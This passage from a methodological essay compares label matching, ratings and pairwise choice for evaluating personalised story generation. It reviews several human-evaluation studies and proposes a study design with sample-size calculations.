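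In the first, they read a random sample of 30 stories and tried to identify the character's traits. They were right about gender 100% of the time and about ethnicity 94% of the time. The paper gives no chance baseline. Guessing would be right about gender roughly half the time, since most characters were male or female, in nearly equal numbers, but it would rarely be right about ethnicity if the question was open-ended. The prompt told the models not to state the traits, though they may not have followed this instruction, as GPT-3.5 usually didn't in the personality stories. The printed examples do state the traits, but they may come from a prompt without this instruction. One begins by introducing "a sturdy 23-year-old Indian man".

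In the second test, each student rated three stories from 1 to 5: one of Aesop's fables, a model-written story with no personal details, and a story whose main character shared the student's traits. The personalised stories averaged 4.22 and the generic ones 3.37.

The two tests used different stories, so they can't show whether a story with more recognisable traits pleases its reader more. But the students also had to state the moral of each story they rated. Excluding "N/A" answers, they got it right for 23 of 24 fables, 23 of 23 generic stories and 25 of 25 personalised ones. They identified the moral almost every time for all three kinds, so recognising it couldn't have predicted which kind they would like best.

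It is also unclear whether the students liked the personalised stories because the characters resembled them. A story about a wrestler in Moscow has more concrete detail than a generic one and might appeal to anyone. Giving each student a story written for another student would have tested this.

GPT-4 also rated the stories, prompted to play a reader with the student's traits. For the personalised stories, its ratings had a rank correlation with the students' ratings of 0.47 on quality but only 0.08 on "personalness", or how much the reader related to the main character. With 26 students, the 95% interval around 0.08 runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. The sample is too small to establish that GPT-4 was worse at judging personalness than quality, but the ratings give no evidence that it could predict which students would relate to their character.

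### Humour that strangers noticed

*When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing recognition with the reader's own response. Thirty-one people aged 61 to 82 each read four first-person stories about changing a health habit. GPT-4o-mini had written two from the participant's answers about what they wanted to change and what got in the way. The other two, both about eating habits, were the same for everyone. One story in each pair was humorous. The researchers didn't tell participants that a model had written the stories or that some were personalised.

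On seven-point scales, participants rated the personalised stories 0.58 points higher for relevance and 0.40 points higher for relatability. When asked to choose the most relevant of the four stories, 26 of the 31 participants picked a personalised one, whereas about half would have done so by chance. When asked which story made them want to read more, 21 picked a personalised one. That result is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so it is weaker evidence than the result for relevance. Some of the gain in relevance may be due to topic, because a story about eating is not very relevant to someone who wants to start walking.

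The humour results are more informative about recognition. Twelve other people rated how funny the stories were, and the humorous version scored higher in 29 of the 31 personalised pairs. The intended readers all rated their enjoyment of humour at 5 or more out of 7. Yet humour didn't significantly change any of their five ratings of the stories, and the estimated effects were all slightly negative. It also had no significant effect on which story made them want to read more.

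Strangers recognised the humour, and the readers liked humour in general, but there is no sign that it made these stories better for them. One participant complained that some of the stories were "trying to be funny and clever", and found this forced "even though I like humor". But the study didn't collect enjoyment ratings, and another participant called one of the humorous stories "fun to read".

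### Fourteen readers and their inferred tastes

Ueda and Takayanagi (2025), in *PREFINE*, tried to infer what a reader likes in a story. Their method has four steps:

1. The reader scores four film synopses from 1 to 10 and comments on each.
2. A language model uses these reviews to describe the reader's taste and then writes a rubric of three to five criteria.
3. The model drafts a new synopsis from a one-sentence premise, without using the reader's preferences.
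4. Playing the reader, it scores the draft on the rubric and suggests changes, then revises the draft. It repeats this up to seven times.

Fourteen graduate students compared the method with two alternatives. Self-Refine also revises its drafts, but uses a fixed rubric of general qualities such as coherence and surprise. The other puts the reader's reviews in the prompt and doesn't revise. For each of four premises, each student scored one story from each method without knowing which method had produced it.

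| Method | Average score | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREFINE | 7.82 | 8.21 | 7.50 | 7.57 | 8.00 | 1.35 |
| Self-Refine | 6.70 | 5.86 | 6.93 | 6.79 | 7.21 | 1.98 |
| Reviews in the prompt | 5.39 | 5.71 | 4.79 | 5.50 | 5.57 | 2.67 |

PREFINE's lead over the prompt with reviews is at least two points on every premise, which is convincing even with 14 participants. Its lead over Self-Refine is less certain. That lead is clear in Ueda and Takayanagi's statistical model, which has separate terms for participants and premises, but about half of it comes from the first premise. On the other three premises it averages 0.71 points, or about two standard errors if the scores are independent.

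Self-Refine was given no information about the readers, but they preferred its stories to those written from their own reviews. Revision may therefore have mattered more than personal information.

Even if PREFINE's lead over Self-Refine were certain, it wouldn't show that PREFINE had captured individual tastes. The criteria in one printed rubric include high stakes, multi-dimensional characters and complex moral issues, which many readers would want. Ueda and Takayanagi argue that PREFINE's advantage should come from personalisation, because GPT-4o rated the general quality of the two methods' stories about equally. But GPT-4o's ratings may not reflect what the graduate students in the study value. Revising some of each student's stories with another student's rubric would be a better test.

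After scoring the stories, the students rated how well their rubric reflected their own criteria. Those who rated it higher also tended to give PREFINE's stories higher scores, but the other two methods showed no such trend. This is some evidence that a label the requester accepts leads to a story they like. However, because the students saw the rubric last, those who had enjoyed the stories may have rated it more kindly. Asking each student to pick their own rubric from a list of five before reading any stories would have avoided this.

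A stranger could probably match some of these stories to their rubrics from shared wording alone. The printed rubric also calls for innovative storytelling and for "autonomy and self-determination" in the characters' actions. After one round of revision, the synopsis says that the summer "unfolds in a non-linear narrative" and ends with the characters' "autonomy and self-determination guiding their decisions". The model playing the reader raised its score for storytelling technique from 5 to 8. A person who wanted innovative storytelling might be less impressed, because the synopsis only states that the narrative is non-linear.

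### Raters who stand in for the reader

Most researchers can't ask the intended reader, so other people or models have to imagine what that reader would think. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tested how well people and models agree when they do this in *PERSONA*. They built 1,586 fictional people from US census data, then had 80 participants play 20 of them, four to each persona, and answer ten questions in character. GPT-4 played the same personas, and its agreement with the human majority was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

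These figures are imprecise. If each question had two equally common answers, changing one answer would change a persona's kappa by 0.2. The paper also contradicts itself about whether GPT-4 agreed with people more or less than other models did. More importantly, there was no real person to ask, so people and GPT-4 may have drawn the same wrong conclusions from a description about someone who fits it.

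In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with a bot, then rated how much they liked the conversation and how closely the bot's style resembled their own. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders answered the same questions "as if they were the users", so their ratings can be compared with those of the real users.

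In one example, a user who was excited about moving out west rated the bot 1 out of 5 for both liking and similarity, while the outsiders' average was 3.67 for both. Across all the conversations, how similar users felt to the bot correlated with how much they liked it, at 0.75 in chats about feelings and 0.67 in chats about facts. The outsiders' similarity ratings were weakly related to how much users liked the bot and had no clear relation to the similarity users felt.

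The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. A user who enjoyed the chat may have rated everything about it highly, which would raise the correlation between their two ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of halo effect in outsiders' ratings too. Numaya's outsiders also agreed little with one another, so even their average could not have predicted the users' ratings very well.

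Imagining someone else's reaction is hard. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathetic replies, annotators struggled to play people such as elite climbers or patients with rare diseases, and their ratings turned into "stereotype-driven role-play". A rater who relies on stereotypes may well prefer a stereotyped portrayal to an accurate one. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators judged answers about code from another user's point of view. They called the task "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming long answers.

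Models may be no better at standing in for the intended reader. In a larger automatic test of PREFINE, GPT-4o scored stories on behalf of film reviewers, using their past reviews. It rated PREFINE only 0.15 points above Self-Refine, while the fourteen real readers rated it 1.12 points above. The two tests used different readers and stories, but when the researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with real reviewers' ratings, the rank correlation was also only 0.41.

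Some model judges also score a reply higher just because it mentions a personal detail. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tailored replies to traits of real chatbot users. Several open-weight models gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned a trait, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions made little difference to human raters. Such a phrase would make a reply very easy to match to its user, yet the human raters judged 54.6% of the tailored replies no better than generic ones. These raters were also not the users themselves, and the paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

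Only the user can verify some personal details. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about a fictional user and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user were stereotypes or inventions. For descriptions of the user's apartment, the figure was 59% across the models. A stranger may think a minimalist apartment fits a software engineer, but the engineer knows whether the description is accurate.

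### What a short label leaves out

Suppose a reader asks for "a sad story" and wants a restrained one, in which nobody weeps and the ending offers no comfort. Two generators write ten stories each. Some are melodramas with sobbing at a graveside, and raters label these "sad" every time. In the restrained ones, a widow keeps paying her husband's phone bill, and raters label these "sad" 60% of the time and "calm" otherwise.

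| Generator | Melodramas | Restrained stories | Match rate | Stories the reader wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 96% | 1 of 10 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 72% | 7 of 10 |

Although Generator A has the higher match rate, the reader would much rather have B. The raters were right that the melodramas are sad, but the label "sad" leaves out most of what the reader wanted.

A longer description can also leave out a story's restraint. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), GPT-4o reduced prize-winning short stories to one-sentence premises and wrote new stories from them. In one original, a father sits drinking on a park bench for hours, "with nothing and no one left to return to". The premise mentions a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair". In GPT-4o's story, the father sits in the dark with a bottle of whiskey and a stuffed lion, then wonders whether he could honour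 his daughter's memory by changing. Raters would presumably call both stories sad.

A reader could ask for a sad story that isn't kitschy, but people disagree about what "kitschy" means. In a pilot study, Klinge and colleagues asked 60 people which story in each pair was kitschier, and they chose GPT-4o's story 50.7% of the time. This near-chance average combined the votes of people who were in effect answering different questions, because they had written down different definitions of "kitsch". Those who meant emotionally charged writing chose GPT-4o's story 68% of the time, and those who meant bad art chose it 31% of the time. In the main study, with 101 people, the figures were 85% and 32%.

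Readers may also not know what they want until they see it. One participant in the health study read two personalised stories involving a bicycle. The small first step was checking the tyre pressure in one story and putting air in the tyres in the other. The participant preferred the second, because just checking the pressure was "too small of a step for me".

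## Label matching, ratings and pairwise choice compared

The table compares the designs of nine label-matching experiments.

| Experiment | Answers | Chance | Unconditioned control | Wrong answers | Leakage check | Raters | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories written to a criterion (2022) | 6 topics or 3 alignments | 17% or 33% | None | Dissimilar labels | None | 25 online participants | None |
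| Faces, Trobriand Islands | 9 | 11% | None | Emotions, actions, "other", "don't know" | Not applicable | Islanders | Free description |
| Persona-Chat (2018) | 2 | 50% | Bots without a persona | Random profile | Word-overlap program | Crowdworkers who had chatted with the bot | Ratings |
| Film dialogues (2025) | 3 | 33% | None | The two most similar biographies | Count of rare words | A trained model, and people for a sample | None |
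| GPT-4's personality stories (2023) | 5-point rating, read as high, neutral or low | 40% | None | Opposite or neutral | Word filter | People and GPT-4 | Questionnaire scores |
| Life stories (2026) | 5 | 20% | For trait scores only | Random participants' profiles | Biographical facts removed | Three language models | Recovered trait scores |
| Human or machine text (2021) | 2 | 50% | Not applicable | The other origin | Not applicable | 780 crowdworkers | Raters' reasons |
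| Sentiment (2026) | 3 | 33% | Titles paired with sentiments at random | The other two sentiments | None | Two linguists | Classifiers |
| Personalised stories (2024) | Not reported | About 50% for gender | None | Not reported | None | 26 students | Ratings by the intended readers |

Correcting for chance makes these match rates easier to compare, but it can't adjust for how easy the wrong answers were to reject.

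Only the Persona-Chat study ran its matching test on text generated without a label. The personalised stories were the only texts judged by their intended readers. None of the nine experiments used all three methods, label matching, ratings and pairwise choice, on the same texts.

### The same chatbots under three protocols

In *Exploiting Persona Information for Diverse Generation of Conversational Responses*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used label matching, ratings and pairwise choice to evaluate chatbots trained for the Persona-Chat task. They designed their model, Persona-CVAE, to give several different replies to the same message, and compared it with five others. Each model wrote five replies per message. Judges gave each set of replies one score of 1 or 0 for being engaging and another for being varied. The judges also did a persona-detection test with one random distractor,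 as in Persona-Chat.

| Model | Persona | Engaging | Varied | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | No | 49% | 26% | 45% |
| CVAE | No | 55% | 88% | 41% |
| Persona-Seq2Seq | Yes | 64% | 29% | 70% |
| Profile Memory | Yes | 67% | 30% | 66% |
| Copying model | Yes | 63% | 33% | 73% |
| Persona-CVAE | Yes | 72% | 90% | 78% |

In a separate pairwise test of three of the models, judges preferred Persona-CVAE to Persona-Seq2Seq 67% of the time and to Profile Memory 60% of the time. They preferred Profile Memory to Persona-Seq2Seq 58% of the time.

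All three protocols put Persona-CVAE first, but they disagree about which model is second. Persona-Seq2Seq is second on detection, while Profile Memory is second on engagingness and in the pairwise test. The disagreement could easily be noise. The gap in detection is only 0.6 standard errors. The paper doesn't give the number of pairwise comparisons, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/43. If there were 43 comparisons per pair of models, a 58% preference would be about one standard error from an even split.

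The results differ more clearly for the CVAE model without a persona, which was among the best models on one test and among the worst on the other. Its replies were almost as varied as the winner's, but judges could not tell which persona they belonged to.

The pairwise test also measured something different from the matching test. Judges had to compare the best reply in each set first, then the variety of the replies, and only then whether the replies expressed the persona. Persona expression could therefore determine the result only if the models tied on the first two criteria.

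Copying probably contributed to the match rate of the winner, Persona-CVAE. If the latest words of a reply match the start of a persona sentence, the model can insert the rest word for word. It also has a mechanism that makes persona words more likely in general. Without that mechanism, a measure of word overlap with the persona fell from 0.041 to 0.005. Song and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation without it, so its effect on persona detection is unknown.

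### How often ratings and rankings disagree

Ratings and direct comparisons of the same texts can give different results. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested both methods on answers by Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. People rated each answer from 1 to 7 and, independently of the ratings, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. When the researchers counted the answer with the higher rating as the winner, the two methods disagreed on 59.4% of 500 comparisons.

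In most of the disagreements, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. The two protocols produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons. That is a lot, since it is about a third of the 41.5% in which both produced a winner. The overall agreement of 40.6% is also not much higher than the 33% expected if the ratings and choices had been unrelated.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's pairwise choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. They also suggest that people value different qualities under each protocol, but their evidence is confusing. According to the abstract, people rate dense answers higher and favour accuracy in pairwise choices, but in one of the printed examples, people preferred the dense answer in the pairwise test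 and marked it down in the ratings.

The protocol can also affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on ratings and another on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a competitor's answers, the rankings model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the ratings model's won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two were less than a point apart.

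Protocols that disagree about many single texts can still agree about which system is better. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in several ways, including marking the errors in a single translation, which determined its score, and choosing the better of two translations. These two methods agreed on only about 55% of individual passages, but they gave the same winner for nine of the ten pairs of translation systems. For the tenth pair, the difference found by pairwise choice was not significant.

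Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of passages, but a bias towards one system, such as keyword leakage, does not. If one generator repeats its label in every story and another never does, adding more stories makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### What pairwise choice gains and loses

The main argument for pairwise choice is that raters don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them and by choosing between pairs, with five experts for each type of painting. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. W was 0.795 for rankings based on pairwise choices and 0.697 for those based on ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many pairwise choices as ratings, but the researchers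 report that agreement was still higher for pairwise choice when they equalised the numbers.

Pairwise choice might have a smaller advantage for stories, since a rater can look at two paintings at once but has to remember one story while reading the other. The pairwise choices also gave only an order, so Zhao and colleagues had to use the ratings to find out whether the best paintings deserved a 3 or a 5.

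Comparing two texts can also draw attention to irrelevant differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used language models as judges and rewrote the answer each judge had liked less. The new version was more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but was meant to keep the same content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in pairwise choices, but it overtook the other answer only about 9% of the time when they scored each one separately.

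Separate scores may seem more stable partly because they are often tied. When two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while the pairwise judges called a tie in only 2% to 7%. Those ties were correct, but a scale can also be too coarse to show a real difference. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that scores and pairwise choices by Llama 3.1 70B conflicted on 23.3% of pairs, including cases where only one method gave a tie. Using a finer scale and averaging over the model's likely scores reduced this to 14.9%.

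These judges were language models, so the rates may not apply to people. Researchers who use pairwise choice should still check whether the winning texts share a trait nobody asked for, such as length.

### Matching a text to an example

A requester may find it easier to point to a story they like than to describe what they want. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, used a test that suits requests made by example. Raters read the opening of a story and a human-written continuation, then chose which of two machine-written continuations was closer to the human one in its level of suspense. Other raters did the same for humour in stand-up routines.

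This is a hybrid of label matching and pairwise choice. The raters choose which of two texts fits a target, and that text isn't necessarily the better or more suspenseful one. In one example, a whale has just told a puffer fish that it likes him. In the human continuation, the whale demands the fish's spikes and threatens to kill him. The raters could choose a version in which a hungry shark circles the pair or one in which the fish wonders whether the whale is joking.

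The study used 120 pairs of continuations. Five people judged each pair in one order and five in the other, giving 1,200 judgments. An answer counted as correct if it matched the scores of a language model that rates suspense and humour from 0 to 100. In each pair, at least one continuation scored within 10 points of the human version, and the two scores differed by at least 20 points. The majority answer matched the model's scores in 94 of 114 cases for suspense (82%) and 91 of 126 for humour (72%), compared with 50% expected by chance.

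Each pair appears twice in these totals, once for each order. Counting each pair only once would still give 95% intervals of about 73% to 92% for suspense and 61% to 83% for humour, so the model's large score differences correspond to something readers notice. The result can't show which generator is better, because the researchers selected pairs for which the model had found a clear difference. They chose this indirect approach because readers disagree so much that comparing the generators directly would have cost too much.

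An example conveys more than the word "suspenseful", but it can also let raters match passages by content alone. A rater may choose the continuation with the shark because both it and the human version contain a threat to the fish's life, without considering how tense either passage feels. A badly written continuation can also be just as suspenseful as a good one.

### One request, two texts, different winners

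Suppose a requester asks for a sad paragraph about Daniel and gets two. The first is stuffed with the label: "Daniel was sad. The house was sad, the rain was sad, and his sad heart was full of sadness." In the second, he lays the table for two and then puts one plate back. Twenty raters judge the paragraphs under each protocol:

| Test | Stuffed text | Quiet text | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who picked "sad" from four labels | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | Stuffed |
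| Average rating for sadness, 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tie |
| Raters who chose it as the better sad story | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Quiet |

Although the two texts tied, raters disagreed more about the quiet one. Every rater gave the stuffed text a 3 or a 4, while half gave the quiet text a 5 and half gave it a 2. If the requester is like the raters who gave the quiet text a 5, it is exactly what they wanted.

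Much of the disagreement between the tests comes from the questions rather than the formats. The stuffed text would have easily won the pairwise choice if the question had been "Which text is more clearly meant to be sad?", and the quiet text would have been rated higher if the raters had scored the quality of the writing.

In the extreme case, a generator could ignore Daniel and return only the word "Sad". Every rater would match it to its label, for a score of 100%. Harder distractors wouldn't lower the score, because "Sad" is as easy to tell from "lonely" as from "cheerful". But raters would presumably give the same text the lowest rating for quality, and in a pairwise test they would prefer almost any paragraph to it.

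Label matching still has advantages over the other protocols. Raters don't know the target label, so they can't persuade themselves that a story fits it, as people often do when a label is suggested to them. They also don't need to read 20 stories to decide what a rating of 4 means.

Label matching also has a known chance baseline, and a generator that ignores its instructions will score close to it. A 50% win rate in pairwise choice can't reveal such a failure, because both systems could be excellent or both useless. An average rating of 3 doesn't reveal it either, unless the same raters also scored texts written without the label.

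### Five claims and how to test them

Researchers can use a high match rate to support at least five claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The text differs by label | A classifier or a reader tells the labels apart better than the unconditioned control would allow |
| Readers recognise the label | Label matching, with the kind of readers the text is for |
| The text satisfies the description | Ratings or pairwise choices by people who have seen the full request |
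| The requester wants the text | The requester's own choice between it and an alternative |
| The system will do the same for new requests | Any of these tests, on requests that played no part in building the system |

A match rate above the control supports the claims that the text differs by label and that readers recognise the label. If the rate is at chance, that is evidence only that those readers don't recognise the label.

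Raters have to know a description to judge whether a text satisfies it. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Guiding Neural Story Generation with Reader Models*, showed people an opening, a goal for the plot and two stories, then asked which story better achieved the goal and which had higher quality. On one set of prompts, people chose the researchers' system over a rival by 57% to 31% for the goal and by 54% to 39% for quality, with the rest tied. Only the lead on the goal was statistically significant. However, the quality question was about quality "to achieve the goal", so the answers don't cleanly separate quality from success at the goal.

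Asking about instruction-following and quality separately also shows where a language model can replace human judges. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts twice, once for how well they followed the instructions and once for overall quality. A language model agreed with the reviewers on 63% of pairs when judging instruction-following, but only 40% when judging quality. The gap is uncertain because there were only 30 pairs, each judged by one reviewer, but higher agreement on instructions would be expected, since the reviewers had a checklist for them.

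A text can satisfy a short description and still not be what the requester wants, because the description leaves out much of what a reader cares about.

No protocol can show by itself that a system will do well on new requests, because the evidence for that also depends on which requests the researcher samples. A thousand more stories about fighting would give a more precise match rate for "fighting", but they wouldn't show whether the generator can write a good plot twist.

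### A study that tests all five

A better study would start by asking people to write a full description of what they want to read and choose a short label for it, such as "sad". The researcher would collect these requests after the system is finished, so that nobody could tune the system to them.

For each request, the study needs four kinds of text:

1. The system's text, written to the full description.
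2. An unconditioned control, written from the same opening without the description or the label.
3. A text that a human writer produced for the same request, which shows how well readers can do when the writer understood the task.
4. Copies of the system's and the human writer's texts in which neutral words replace the label and words closely tied to it.

Masked human texts are necessary as a baseline because masking damages any story. If masking lowers the match rate from 80% to 70% for human texts but from 80% to 45% for the system's texts, the system probably relied much more on obvious words.

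Raters who haven't seen the request would choose from a list that includes labels similar to the requested one, along with "none of these". If the request was for a sad story, the list might include "lonely", "regretful" and "calm". The requester should confirm that these labels would be wrong. If a lonely story would have pleased the requester as much, including "lonely" makes the test harder without making it more relevant to their preference. The researcher should report the "none of these" answers separately.

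After choosing a label, the raters would see the full description and rate from 1 to 5 how well the text satisfies it. A different group would rate the writing quality without doing the matching task, so that looking for a label doesn't influence their ratings. This group should read some practice stories first.

Finally, each requester would choose between the story written for them and one the same system wrote for another person who picked the same short label. If two people asked for something "sad" and each prefers their own story, the system has used details from their descriptions beyond the label. The requesters shouldn't be told which story is theirs, although they may recognize it from the details.

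### How many judgments it needs

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To compare two match rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each system needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments. For match rates of 0.60 and 0.50, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385 per system. The 2022 story study had roughly 183 topic judgments per system. Detecting a difference half as large, between 0.60 and 0.55, would take about 1,530.

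Showing that the label had any effect takes far fewer judgments. If the system scores 0.60 and the unconditioned control 0.30, about 40 judgments of each are enough. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a generator follows its labels but far too small to rank it against a similar one.

The 385 judgments have to be independent. With five raters per text and a correlation of 0.5 between ratings of the same text, the study needs 1,155 judgments of 231 texts per system. Having each person read different texts is more efficient, since generating more stories is easy. The texts should also cover many requests, because stories written to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Each rater should read equally many texts from both systems, so that a habit of answering "sad" affects both scores.

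The 1,200 judgments in the suspense and humour study took about 72 hours at $35 an hour, or roughly $2.10 each. At that price, 385 judgments would cost about $810. Reading one short story and choosing a label may take less time than comparing two continuations with a third.

The requesters' choices need a separate sample-size calculation because they are compared with an even split. If requesters prefer their own story 70% of the time, a study with 47 requesters, each making one choice, has an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the study needs 194 requesters for the same chance.
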